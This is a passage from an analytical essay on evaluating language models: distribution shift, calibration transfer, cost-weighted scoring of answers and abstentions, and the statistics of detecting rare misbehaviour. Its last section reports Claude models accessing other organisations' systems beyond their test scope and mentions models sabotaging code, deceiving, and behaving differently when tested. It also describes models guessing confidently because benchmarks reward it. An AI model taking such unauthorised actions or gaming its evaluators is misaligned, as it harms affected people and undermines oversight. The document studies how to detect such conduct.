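Sometimes the correct answer changes. Suppose a government revises its tax rules, and 200 of the 720 correct answers given at 0.9 confidence become wrong. Answers at 0.9 are now right 65% of the time. The false positive rate rises from 40% to 70% (280 of 400), and the false negative rate rises from 10% to 13% (80 of 600). Machine learning researchers call this concept shift, meaning that P(Y given X) has changed. The questions and the model's answers and confidences are the same as before, so an evaluator can detect the change only by grading answers against the new rules.

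Calibration and error rates also can't be relied on when a hidden common cause changes. Van Amsterdam's example is predicting lung cancer from yellow fingers, when smoking causes both. For language models, the hidden cause might be benchmark questions leaking into the training data, which could make the model both more confident and more often right on those questions. Users' own questions would not have leaked, so both calibration and error rates could differ on them.

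### Whether the source of the data settles the criterion

If the cause of a shift determines which measurement remains valid, it may also determine which criterion is fair. Anthis and Veitch (2023) draw a similar connection in *Causal Context Connects Counterfactual Fairness to Robust Prediction and Group Fairness*. Counterfactual fairness requires that a person would have received the same prediction had they belonged to another group. Nobody can observe that directly, so they look for a measurable criterion that is equivalent to it. Which criterion is equivalent depends on how group and outcome became linked in the data.

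| Source of the link | Example | Equivalent criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | Police record crimes by one group more often | Equal shares of positive predictions |
| Selection on the outcome | Sick people and wealthier people are both more likely to have lab tests | Equal error rates |
| Selection on the predictors | A bank's customers differ from other people in both finances and group | Calibration within groups |

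In the lab data, wealth is linked to the test results only through the disease. Rich and poor people who are sick have the same distribution of results, as do rich and poor people who are healthy, so a prediction based on the results has equal error rates for rich and poor. In the bank's data, group is linked to repayment only through the customer's finances, so customers with the same finances are equally likely to repay, whatever their group. The first case corresponds to label shift and the second to covariate shift, with groups in place of populations.

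Anthis and Veitch also show that the counterfactually fair predictor can be more accurate than an ordinary one in a population without the selection effect. They tested this on income data with an artificial group added. Under selection on the outcome, the fair predictor was less accurate on the biased data (86.1% against 87.7%) but more accurate on the unbiased data (86.6% against 85.7%).

A coarse score can be miscalibrated for some groups even if it ignores group membership. Suppose a bank gives the same score to customers whose finances imply a 10% risk of default and to others whose finances imply 30%. If the riskier customers make up a larger share of one group than of the other among people with that score, the same score will correspond to a higher default rate in that group.

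The result also doesn't help an evaluator choose a criterion for a model's answers. It depends on the assumption that changing someone's group would not change the outcome, but Du and colleagues found that changing the language of a question often changes whether the model gets it right. The model's confidence should then change with the language too, so counterfactual fairness would be the wrong goal for it. For people, Anthis and Veitch acknowledge that it is unclear what the counterfactual means. For example, it is unclear whether a Black defendant would have grown up in the same neighbourhood if he had been white. Matched translations avoid this problem for a model's answers, so there is less need for a statistical stand-in for the counterfactual.

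Their analysis is more useful for deciding which figures to trust in a biased sample. Suppose a log of user complaints contains every wrong answer in language A but only a quarter of the correct ones, regardless of confidence. Of the answers given with 0.9 confidence, 180 are correct and 80 are wrong, so a perfectly calibrated model appears to be right only 69% of the time. The log still gives the correct error rates of 40% and 10%. If the log instead contained too many questions on one topic, the error rates could be misleading, but the measured calibration would still be correct, provided the score was not too coarse.

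### How well calibration transfers in practice

The best evidence on languages comes from *Shared Doubt* (Kyriakou, Ulmer and Titov, 2026). The study trained a simple classifier to predict, from a model's internal state, whether its answer to a French question was correct, then applied the classifier unchanged to five other languages. The classifier's ranking ability tended to fall as languages became less similar to French. On one set of factual questions, its AUROC for Qwen3 8B was 0.82 in French and Spanish but 0.64 in Japanese. Calibration depended more on how close the model's accuracy was in the two languages, which the paper attributes to label shift.

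Label shift can't be the whole explanation. On a second set of questions, Qwen3 was right 27% of the time in French and 22% in Russian, but its calibration error rose from 0.16 to 0.42. By Bayes' rule, a pure label shift of that size would change the confidence the model should report by at most seven percentage points. A correction based only on the new accuracy would therefore have left most of the error in place.

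Differences in difficulty can be just as disruptive. In *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026) used one set of maths problems to learn a correction for the confidence of two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B. They then applied it to a harder or easier set, or to the other model. Negative numbers in the table are improvements over the uncorrected confidence.

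| Correction learned from | Applied to | Change in calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Llama, easier problems | Llama, harder problems | −0.209 |
| Llama, harder problems | Llama, easier problems | +0.189 |
| Qwen, easier problems | Qwen, harder problems | −0.034 |
| Qwen, harder problems | Qwen, easier problems | +0.242 |
| Llama, easier problems | Qwen, easier problems | −0.003 |
| Qwen, easier problems | Llama, easier problems | +0.458 |
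| Llama, harder problems | Qwen, harder problems | −0.185 |
| Qwen, harder problems | Llama, harder problems | −0.527 |

A correction learned from hard problems presumably lowers confidence too much on easy ones. Even corrections that helped on a different set of problems could leave large errors. A correction learned from easier problems reduced Llama's calibration error on the harder problems from 0.622 to about 0.41, while one learned from the harder problems reduced it to 0.064.

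Results are mixed on whether calibration carries over from one subject to another. *CALIBER* (2026) reports that training a model to state its confidence on maths problems also improved its calibration on science and trivia questions. *Towards Reliable Truth-Aligned Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models* (2026) transferred a learned correction between three sets of factual questions. The correction reduced calibration error by about 14 points on average, but worked less well on questions about obscure people and things. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found no reliable transfer between factual recall, logic and maths. Calibration seems to transfer somewhat between related subjects, but nobody has a good way to tell in advance whether two subjects are related enough.

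Comparing Brier scores across tasks can hide a failure to transfer. *TRACE* (Xu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested a way of estimating confidence from a model's uncertainty at each step of writing an answer. The method's AUROC fell from 0.847 on trivia to 0.654 on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, yet its Brier score improved from 0.160 to 0.091. The model got only 86 of the 817 TruthfulQA questions right, so simply stating 10.5% confidence every time would have scored 0.094.

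A new version of a model can also have different calibration at the same accuracy. In the life expectancy test by Michael and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 scored 54.0% and its predecessor, Sonnet 3.7, scored 54.5%, but calibration error was higher for the newer model, at 0.063 compared with 0.040. Its overconfidence also rose faster with difficulty. *Models in the Same Family are NOT Trust-Equivalent* (Rai, Kothari and colleagues, 2025) compared three sizes of Llama 2 and found that calibration differed substantially, with no consistent pattern by size. All of these models are old, but there is no obvious reason to expect calibration to carry over more reliably between newer ones.

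### From a benchmark to a deployment

With no data from the deployment, a benchmark supports claims only about the same version of the model answering a similar mix of questions. Ungraded answers from the deployment can extend those claims, but only with an assumption about the kind of shift. Suppose the application accepted 80% of answers on the benchmark and now accepts 65%. Moreo describes two ways to estimate the new accuracy:

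- Under covariate shift, the evaluator averages the confidences: 0.65 × 0.9 + 0.35 × 0.4 = 72.5%.
- Under label shift, the evaluator uses the old error rates. If p is the new accuracy, then 0.9p + 0.4(1 − p) = 0.65, so p = 50%.

The same ungraded data are compatible with accuracies more than 20 points apart. Occasionally the data rule out one assumption. If the application accepted only 20% of answers, the label-shift formula would give an accuracy of −40%, so the change could not be a pure label shift. But after the change in tax rules, the application would still accept 80% of answers, and both methods would report an accuracy of 80% when the true accuracy was 60%. *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels* (2023) offers a similar method for calibration, which also depends on the assumption of label shift.

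A small graded sample is much more informative. Suppose an evaluator grades 100 random answers from the deployment, all given with 0.9 confidence. If the model is still calibrated, about 84 to 96 of them will be correct in 19 out of 20 such samples. After the label shift in the example, the range would be about 60 to 78. Ma and colleagues found that even 50 graded answers could substantially improve calibration. To check error rates, the evaluator must also grade discarded answers. The sample should come from real use because some models behave differently when tested. The evaluator needs a new sample whenever the developer updates the model or the facts change.

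Evaluators can also make the benchmark more informative by including populations that differ widely. Van Amsterdam points out that if calibration and error rates both stay the same in a new setting, the setting probably wasn't very different from the old one. A model that stays calibrated on topics where its accuracy ranges from 40% to 90% provides better evidence, even though its error rates vary, because its calibration has held under the kind of change that deployment is likely to bring.

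## Costs of error, guessing and abstention

A wrong answer to a trivia question wastes a moment, while a wrong answer about a drug dose can put someone in hospital. Calibration and error rates count the two mistakes equally. On one view, which comes from decision theory, no statistical criterion should therefore govern by itself:

1. A model's mistakes and silences matter because of their effects on people.
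2. The same mistake does more harm in some uses than in others.
3. A measure that weighs mistakes the same way everywhere will therefore rank models wrongly for some uses.
4. An evaluator should instead estimate what each outcome costs and prefer the model with the best total.

Loi and Heitz reasoned this way when they asked how much Ann and Bob gained from film recommendations, rather than how often the service misjudged their tastes. The first three steps are hard to dispute. Step 4 is more contentious because the total may combine gains and losses that fall on different people.

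### When an answer is worth giving

Let a correct answer earn 1 point, an abstention 0, and a wrong answer −L. If an answer has a probability p of being correct, giving it earns p − (1 − p)L on average. This is above 0 exactly when

p > L/(1 + L)

If the right-hand side is t, then L = t/(1 − t), so someone who wants answers only above a confidence of t is in effect deducting L points for a mistake. A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a penalty of 1 point, 0.75 to 3 points, and 0.9 to 9 points.

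The same calculation applies to a whole set of answers, so a model does better than it would by never answering if its predictive value is above t. In the running example, 90% of accepted answers are right in each language, so the application is worth using in either one if a mistake loses fewer than 9 points. It is much more useful in A. If a mistake loses 1 point, the application earns 640 points per 1,000 questions in A and 160 in B.

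Abstaining can also do harm. Suppose someone needs an answer tonight, so an abstention scores −0.5 instead of 0, while a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong one −3. Answering then has the higher expected score when p − 3(1 − p) > −0.5, where p is the probability that the answer is correct. This lowers the threshold for answering from 0.75 to 0.625.

### How the ranking depends on the cost

Suppose two models answer the same 100 questions.

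| | Model P | Model Q |
|---|---|---|
| Correct / wrong / abstained | 60 / 30 / 10 | 40 / 6 / 54 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% |
| Share of non-correct responses that are wrong guesses | 75% | 10% |
| Predictive value | 67% | 87% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs 0 (t = 0) | 60 | 40 |
| Score if it costs 1 (t = 0.5) | 30 | 34 |
| Score if it costs 3 (t = 0.75) | −30 | 22 |
| Score if it costs 9 (t = 0.9) | −210 | −14 |

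P is more accurate, but Q guesses less and scores higher when a mistake loses as many points as a correct answer gains. If a correct answer gains one point and a mistake loses L points, P scores 60 − 30L and Q scores 40 − 6L. The two scores are equal at L = 5/6, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of t = L/(1 + L) = 5/11, or about 0.45. P is the better model below that threshold, and Q is better above it. At t = 0.9, both scores are negative, so a user would do better with no model.

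This comparison assumes that each model's behaviour is fixed, but if P reports its confidence in each answer, an application can discard the doubtful ones. If 24 of P's 44 least confident answers are wrong and 20 are correct, discarding all 44 would give P the same record as Q.

Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes these three kinds of measure for real models. Its benchmark, which Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, describe, began with 6,000 factual questions on 42 topics. Models answer without search or other tools, and the prompt tells them that abstaining is better than being wrong. A second model grades each response as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. The measures are:

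- **Accuracy:** correct / all questions
- **Hallucination rate:** incorrect / (incorrect + partly correct + not attempted)
- **Net score:** 100 × (correct − incorrect) / all questions

Jackson and colleagues chose to subtract 1 point for each mistake in the net score, so it suits a user whose threshold is 0.5. In November 2025, a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 36 on this score.

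The table uses the autumn 2026 results from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a harder version of the benchmark. The firm lists only the leaders on each measure, so the figures marked with an asterisk come from applying the formulas to its rounded figures.

| | Correct | Incorrect | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68% | 22%* | 69%* | 46 |
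| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59%* | 5%* | 11% | 54 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high effort) | at most 48%* | about 2%* | 4% | at most 46* |

Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, Carbon the highest net score and Argon the lowest hallucination rate. Fable 5.1 and Carbon tie at a threshold of about 0.35, so Fable 5.1 is the better choice only if a mistake does less than about half as much harm as a correct answer does good. Argon can outscore Carbon only if a mistake does at least roughly four times as much harm as a correct answer does good.

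The hallucination rate is the least useful of the three by itself, because a model that knows little can still get a low rate by saying it doesn't know. On an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard, a tiny model called MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate, 1%. Penalizing mistakes also isn't right for every task. Artificial Analysis (2025) argues that a model should never make up facts, but that in coding, an attempt that might not work can still be useful.

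### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Most benchmarks report accuracy, which sets t to 0. An abstention then scores the same as a wrong answer, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right raises the expected score. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum et al., 2025) compares models to students who bluff in exams. On every such test, a model that always guesses will outscore an otherwise identical model that admits when it is unsure. Developers use these scores to decide which models and training methods to keep, so guessing persists even though they know several ways to reduce it.

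Kalai and colleagues trace many of the errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, rather than to the grading. A model can't work out a person's birthday from other facts about them, so it has to have seen the date, preferably often. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to say "I don't know" instead, but the benchmarks discourage that. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but possibly less than for a fair answer that contained made-up facts.

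Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target in the question. The prompt would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. (The paper gives the penalty for t = 0.75 as 2, but its formula gives 3.) If the penalty isn't stated, developers have to trade accuracy against errors, as with P and Q, and no imperfect model is best for every penalty. If the prompt states the penalty, a single model can adjust its guessing to be best for all of them. Kalai and colleagues want these instructions added to the benchmarks that developers already care about, because a few extra hallucination tests would not outweigh the other benchmarks.

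A follow-up paper, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), describes two real models much like P and Q. OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini answered 4,326 short factual questions from the SimpleQA benchmark, first without a scoring rule and then with an instruction to always make their best guess.

| Correct / wrong / no answer | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
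|---|---|---|
| No rule stated | 20.6% / 76.8% / 2.6% | 16.0% / 20.8% / 63.2% |
| Told to guess | 20.2% / 79.3% / 0.4% | 21.8% / 76.7% / 1.5% |

Without the instruction, o4-mini was more accurate, but only because it guessed more. When both models guessed, GPT-5-mini got slightly more right. An accuracy table would have ranked o4-mini first, although its behaviour is preferable only when a mistake does less than about a twelfth as much harm as a correct answer does good.

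The study also shows that a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected a useful safeguard. Four leading models from the previous winter answered each question twice and abstained if their two answers disagreed. When no scoring rule was stated, this reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models, with Grok 4's falling from 49% to 36%. When the stated penalty for a wrong answer was 1 point, the safeguard raised every model's score, with GPT-5's rising from 0.18 to 0.30 points per question.

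### Whether models obey a stated penalty

Stated targets are useful only if models respond to them, and the four models in that study did so to some extent. Stating a penalty of 1 raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 even without the safeguard, and all four models abstained more as the threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four scored lower than a model that never answers. At 0.75, this means that fewer than 75% of the answers they gave were right, so they still guessed much too often.

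More abstention does not prove that a model is following the threshold it was given. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Adding an instruction to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91% at a threshold of 0.75. With that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 lowered the rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have increased it. The models abstained more because they were offered the option, and the threshold had almost no effect.

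Moon also looked at individual questions. A model that follows the rule and doesn't change its beliefs would never decline a question at one threshold and answer it at a higher one. Without the extra line, one version made decisions inconsistent with the rule on 40% of the questions.

The small models Moon tested evidently fail to decide correctly when to withhold an answer, even when told how likely they are to be right. Each prompt gave the model's own answer, the chance that it was correct, and a threshold. If the chance was 70%, for example, the model should have given the answer at a threshold of 0.5 and withheld it at 0.9. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037.

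Larger models are better at deciding when to abstain, but they still do it poorly. Moon reports that in a study by Kumaran and colleagues, large models abstained more as the confidence required to answer rose, yet GPT-4o declined 47% of questions even when told that 10% confidence was enough to answer. In another 2026 test, RiskEval, the abstention rate hardly changed with the penalty for wrong answers.

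*I-CALM* (Zong, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests a fuller prompt that asks for the model's confidence, announces a scoring rule and adds principles such as truthfulness and humility. A correct answer scores 1, a wrong one −1 and an abstention 0.4. If p is the probability that the answer is correct, answering has the higher expected score when p − (1 − p) > 0.4, or p > 0.7. The table shows results for GPT-5 mini on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure subjects. The last column applies the scoring rule to the published rates.

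| Prompt | Share answered | Wrong among those answered | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 97% | 53% | −0.05 |
| Say "I don't know" if uncertain | 29% | 22% | 0.45 |
| I-CALM | 56% | 36% | 0.34 |
| (Never answering) | 0% | – | 0.40 |

Under the payoffs stated in the I-CALM prompt, the model would have scored higher by always abstaining, and higher still with the simple instruction. Zong and colleagues instead judged whether it abstained on the right questions. After each abstention, they made the model guess to see what it would have answered. With I-CALM, it withheld 64% of the answers that would have been wrong and kept 81% of those that would have been right. With the simple instruction, it withheld 88% of the wrong answers but kept only 47% of the right ones. That instruction also made another model, Llama-3-8B, decline nearly every question. If an abstention scores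 zero, the two prompts tie for GPT-5 mini when the penalty for a mistake is about equal to the reward for a correct answer, so here too the better prompt depends on the stakes.

A developer can also use separate software to compare the model's confidence with a threshold and decide whether to abstain. Moon did this with the probability that each model gave to its answer being "True", after correcting it for miscalibration. This worked better than the "I abstain" line at a threshold of 0.5, but it did worse at 0.75 when Moon applied a correction from one set of questions to another. Separate software applies the threshold consistently, but it still needs confidence that stays calibrated on new questions.

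### Rewarding honest confidence

If software relies on a model's reported confidence, the model should be scored in a way that does not reward misreporting it. A scoring rule is proper if a model that assigns probability p to its answer being correct gets its best expected score by reporting p.

The Brier score is proper. If the model reports q, the penalty is (1 − q)² when the answer is right and q² when it is wrong. The expected penalty is therefore

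p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, and the first is smallest when q = p. The absolute difference between confidence and outcome is not a proper score, though it looks just as reasonable. If p is 0.6, an honest report has an expected difference of 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, while a report of 1 has only 0.4. Training a model on that score would teach it to exaggerate its certainty.

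Proper scoring rules have a close connection with the costs of errors. As Moon notes, they are mixtures of the scores for particular thresholds. To see this for the Brier score, let a correct answer earn 1, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention t. This is the earlier scoring on a different scale, with the same threshold. Suppose an application answers whenever the reported confidence is above t, and average its score over every t from 0 to 1. The result is

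½ × (1 + accuracy − Brier score)

In language A, for example, this is ½ × (1 + 0.8 − 0.12) = 0.84. So for a fixed set of answers, a lower Brier score means a better average result across all levels of stakes, weighted equally. An evaluator who cares mainly about medical uses has no reason to weight them equally and should look at the high thresholds separately.

Subramani, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *The ACUTE Protocol*, propose a score that allows this. They call it EURO, for "expected utility renormalized by the oracle", and it treats the threshold t as the level of risk in the task:

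EURO(t) = [(1 − t) × TP + t × TN] / [(1 − t) × all correct answers + t × all wrong answers]

TP is the number of correct answers accepted at the threshold, and TN is the number of wrong answers rejected. The denominator is the value a perfect judge of the same answers would get, so the score runs from 0 to 1. Subramani and colleagues plot the score against t and report the area under the curve overall and for low risk (t below 1/3), medium risk and high risk (t of 2/3 or more).

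ACUTE produces confidence scores by training a classifier to predict, from a model's internal activity, whether an output is correct. The table compares ACUTE's average results for six models with those from the models' own confidence and from a standard statistical correction. The task was choosing software tools and filling in their inputs.

| Source of the confidence | Calibration error | Low risk | Medium risk | High risk | Overall |
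|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own confidence | 0.22 | 0.28 | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| Standard correction | 0.02 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| ACUTE (middle layers) | 0.06 | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.87 |

The standard correction had the lowest calibration error, but ACUTE's confidence led to better decisions at every level of risk. An evaluator who ranked the methods by calibration would have chosen the wrong one. ACUTE's advantage was much smaller for summaries of scientific papers, where the overall figures were 0.78 for ACUTE and 0.77 for the correction.

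EURO scores can look more impressive than they are. When half of the answers are correct, the area under the whole curve equals one minus the Brier score, so a useless method that reports 0.5 for every answer scores 0.75. EURO is also unsuitable for comparing languages. At a threshold of 0.95, the application in the running example would reject every answer in both languages, yet its EURO would be higher in B (0.95) than in A (0.83) because more of the rejected answers in B are wrong. Subramani and colleagues designed the score to compare ways of estimating confidence in the same answers, and it should be used only for that.

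### Who sets the costs

All of these scores require someone to decide how bad a mistake is. Kalai and colleagues wrote in 2025 that penalties based on real harm would be ideal but impractical, because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. In a later paper, they point out that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer best, no answer second and a wrong answer worst. That ranking is compatible with every threshold between 0 and 1, so it gives no basis for choosing between P and Q.

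Letting developers choose the threshold is risky. The maker of P can win the comparison by choosing 0.4, and the maker of Q by choosing 0.5, and both figures sound reasonable. An evaluator can prevent this by fixing the costs before seeing any results, or by publishing scores for several costs so that readers can use the ones that fit their situation. The model's users are a better source for these costs than its maker. They may not be able to quantify the harm of a mistake, but they can often say how sure they would want the model to be before acting on its answer.

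The same question can have different stakes for different people. Zong and colleagues imagine an injured person asking a friend how long they have to file a claim. A friend who knows the law only from television should say "I don't know", but one who has just filed a case in the same court might reasonably answer, especially if the deadline is close and the injured person can't afford a lawyer. Silence does little harm to someone who has a lawyer, but it may cause someone without one to miss the deadline, so it makes sense to require less confidence before answering them.

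### Whether one person's gain can make up for another's loss

Suppose an update turns 300 abstentions about films into correct answers and 50 abstentions about drug doses into wrong ones. If the penalty for every mistake is 3 points, the update raises the total by 150 and the rule favours it. That penalty is far too low for a wrong dose, and at 20 points the update would lower the total by 700. But a higher penalty doesn't solve the problem, because enough correct answers about films will outweigh the wrong doses however large the penalty is. With 1,500 new correct answers about films, the total would rise even at 20 points per wrong dose.

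The people who received the wrong doses could fairly object that other people's enjoyment does not compensate them. John Rawls similarly argued that utilitarianism applies to a whole society a way of choosing that suits one person. One person can sensibly accept a small risk of a bad answer in return for many good ones, since the same person gets both.

A defender of the cost view can reply that most users ask about both films and medicines, so each gains over time from a policy that maximises the total. This is a good reply when the same people bear the losses and enjoy the gains. It fails for speakers of different languages, because someone who uses the model only in language B gets nothing from better answers in language A. It also fails when the harm is too severe for later gains to make up for.

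An evaluator should therefore add up costs within each group before adding them across groups, and check that the model does better than abstaining in every group. It does so when its predictive value is above t in each one. This check gives equal treatment of accepted answers a practical purpose that it lacked as an abstract criterion. A minimum standard for each group would go further and rule out some trade-offs.

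### One model for users with different stakes

People who use a model released to the public have many different thresholds. The table shows what three users would earn from 1,000 questions in language A if the application uses a threshold of 0.5 for everyone, and if each user applies their own.

| User's threshold | Cost of a mistake | Score with a shared threshold of 0.5 | Score with the user's own threshold |
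|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.43 | 686 | 714 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 480 | 480 |
| 0.95 | 19 | −800 | 0 |

The shared threshold makes little difference to the first user and none to the second, but it badly harms the third, who should not be relying on this model at all. If the application shows the model's confidence, each user can apply the right threshold without telling the developer their stakes.

As in the film example, this works only if the model's confidence is calibrated for that user's questions. If answers given with 0.9 confidence are right only 70% of the time in Tamil, a Tamil speaker with a threshold of 0.75 will accept them and lose an average of 0.2 points on each. The cost view therefore supports calibration within groups instead of replacing it.

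Many people ignore stated confidence, however, and Kalai and colleagues suggest that withholding doubtful answers from them may be better. The application then needs a confidence threshold for answering. At a very cautious threshold of 0.95, the first user in the table would get no answers and lose all 714 points. It is better to set the threshold by topic, with a higher one for drug doses than for films, or to ask how the person plans to use the answer.

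Setting confidence thresholds by stakes would normally mean using the same threshold for every language and accepting the unequal error rates that result. Someone who asks about a drug dose in language B risks as much from a wrong answer as someone who asks in language A. The exception is when speakers of B have fewer doctors or websites to turn to if the model declines. Going without an answer then harms them more, so they have reason to want answers at a lower confidence than speakers of A would accept.

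## Testing for rare misbehaviour

A model that sabotages a company's code once in 10,000 tasks could do more damage than one that often gets film trivia wrong. Evaluators therefore look for misconduct that most tests will never show. Here, a positive is an output in which the model deceives, sabotages or otherwise causes harm. A detector, often another AI model, reads the output and assigns the score.

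### Why most flags can be wrong

Suppose a detector catches 95% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones. The table shows the results for a million outputs at two base rates.

| | 1 in 10,000 is bad | 1 in 100 is bad |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outputs: flagged / missed | 95 / 5 | 9,500 / 500 |
| Good outputs: flagged / not flagged | 9,999 / 989,901 | 9,900 / 980,100 |
| False positive rate | 1% | 1% |
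| False negative rate | 5% | 5% |
| Share of flags that are right | 0.9% | 49% |

The detector has the same error rates in both columns, but when bad outputs are very rare, even a small share of good outputs wrongly flagged far outnumbers them. Two deployments with these base rates would therefore have equal error rates but very different predictive values, as follows from Chouldechova's identity.

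The problem doesn't show up in other common measures. If we score a flag as 1 and no flag as 0, the detector's AUROC is 0.97 at either base rate. Accuracy is even more misleading, because at a base rate of 1 in 10,000, a detector that never flagged anything would classify 99.99% of outputs correctly, while this one classifies 99.0% correctly.

Catching more of the bad outputs would barely help, because even if the detector caught all 100, only 1% of its flags would be correct. Cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.01% would raise the share of correct flags to 49%.

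A detector can be useful even when nearly all its flags are wrong. Reading all 10,094 flagged outputs would uncover 95 bad ones, whereas reading the same number of outputs chosen at random would uncover about one.

After Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, Anthropic searched for other incidents. According to its report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company scanned about 481 million transcripts (records of a model's work) for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The review found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and no others as serious. A false positive rate of just 0.1% in the review would have produced about 9,200 false alarms alongside those four incidents.

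Finding four out of four known incidents does not show that the search catches nearly everything. A search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four 5% of the time. The four were also not a random sample, since incidents that somebody has already found are probably easier to find than the rest.

Anthropic's first scan, of about 141,000 transcripts, had found only three of the four. It missed the fourth because the company's search for relevant transcripts had overlooked the set containing it, a kind of failure that a detector's error rates don't measure.

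### When nobody knows the base rate

Hedden argued for calibration on the grounds that a score should be equally strong evidence wherever it appears. This is an attractive goal for a misconduct detector too, but a developer needs to know the base rate of misconduct to achieve it.

Suppose a developer builds a detector using equal numbers of good and bad outputs, and 90% of the outputs that score 0.9 are bad. If bad outputs are rarer in use but otherwise look the same, the developer can correct the score with Bayes' rule. If 1 output in 10,000 is bad, the odds that an output with this score is bad fall from 9:1 to 9:9,999, so the corrected score is 0.09%. If 1 in 100 is bad, it is 8.3%. The developer can't tell which probability to report without knowing the base rate.

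Grading a random sample of outputs can show how often a model misbehaves, but if the misbehaviour is rare, the sample must be very large. If 1 in 10,000 outputs is bad, a sample of 10,000 has a 37% chance of containing no bad ones, and an evaluator would have to grade about 100,000 to find ten. Graders also find some kinds of misconduct hard to recognise, such as a subtle flaw in a program.

Predictive value is easier to check once the detector is in use. At the lower base rate, an evaluator who read 1,000 randomly chosen flagged outputs would find about nine bad ones. This would show how much to trust a flag but not how many bad outputs the detector had missed. If the detector caught only 10% of all bad outputs and had a correspondingly lower false positive rate, the sample would still contain about nine.

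A good calibration figure doesn't offer much reassurance either. A detector that gave every output a score of 0 would have a calibration error of only 0.0001 at this base rate. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that models can take actions at very low probabilities and that standard calibration measures won't reveal them. An action with a probability of 1 in 10,000 would happen about 100 times in a million outputs.

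### Constructed and natural examples

To measure how much misbehaviour a detector misses, an evaluator needs outputs already known to be bad. Natural examples are scarce, so evaluators often construct them, for example by instructing a model to misbehave. The error rates measured on these examples carry over to real use even if misbehaviour is much rarer there (a change called label shift), provided the detector responds to constructed and natural misconduct in the same way.

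Suppose the detector catches 99% of crude sabotage and 59% of subtle sabotage. It will catch 95% of the constructed examples if 90% of them are crude, but only 63% of natural sabotage if 90% of it is subtle. The evaluator's 95% figure would be wrong for natural sabotage because the mix has changed, even though the detector catches each kind at the same rate.

The false positive rate may also differ between testing and real use. Good outputs in a test set may be short and simple, while real ones include outputs from long technical tasks, which a detector may be more likely to flag by mistake. If the rate is 2% in use instead of 1%, the share of flags that are correct falls from 0.9% to 0.5%.

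Natural examples also have limitations, because a rate of misbehaviour observed in one setting may not apply to another. When the UK AI Security Institute tested the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, the model took actions beyond the scope of the test in 9 of 43 runs, and these affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the model internet access and that the cyber safeguards were off. The observed rate was 21%, but with so few runs the true rate in that setting could be anywhere from about 10% to 36%. An office manager can't use these figures to estimate how often the model would misbehave when sorting invoices.

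The test was still informative because it showed, in only dozens of runs, that the model would do such things at all. Evaluators should test the situations where misconduct is most likely if they want to know whether it is possible, but they need a sample of ordinary use to estimate how common it is.

### What a clean result leaves open

Suppose instead that an evaluator runs 1,000 independent trials and sees no misconduct. If the model misbehaves with probability r in each trial, the chance of a clean result is (1 − r)^1,000. Setting this equal to 5% gives:

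r = 1 − 0.05^(1/1,000) ≈ 0.003

The result therefore puts an upper limit of about 0.3% on the rate at 95% confidence, meaning that a model with a higher rate would have had less than a 5% chance of passing. The probability that the true rate is below 0.3% is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on what we had reason to believe before the test.

If a model misbehaves in none of n independent trials, the 95% upper confidence limit on its rate of misbehaviour is roughly 3/n. After 1,000 clean trials, the rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 bad outputs in every million. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 at the same confidence level takes about 30,000 clean trials, and ruling out 1 in a million takes about 3 million.

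These figures hold only if the evaluator notices every incident. After 1,000 trials without a confirmed incident, the upper bound on the rate is 0.32% if the detector catches 95% of incidents and 0.48% if it catches 63%.

The usual statistical bounds on how often a model misbehaves assume that the trials are independent. An evaluator might run ten tasks 100 times each and report 1,000 clean trials. But if the model always misbehaves on certain tasks and never on others, the repetitions add no information. Ten clean tasks, drawn at random from those the model will face, show with 95% confidence only that it misbehaves on at most 26% of tasks. Evaluators should therefore report how many different tasks they tested as well as how many runs they made.

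### When a pass counts as evidence

A clean result supports the claim that a model is safe only to the extent that an unsafe model would probably have failed. The likelihood ratio makes this exact:

likelihood ratio = chance that a safe model passes / chance that an unsafe model passes

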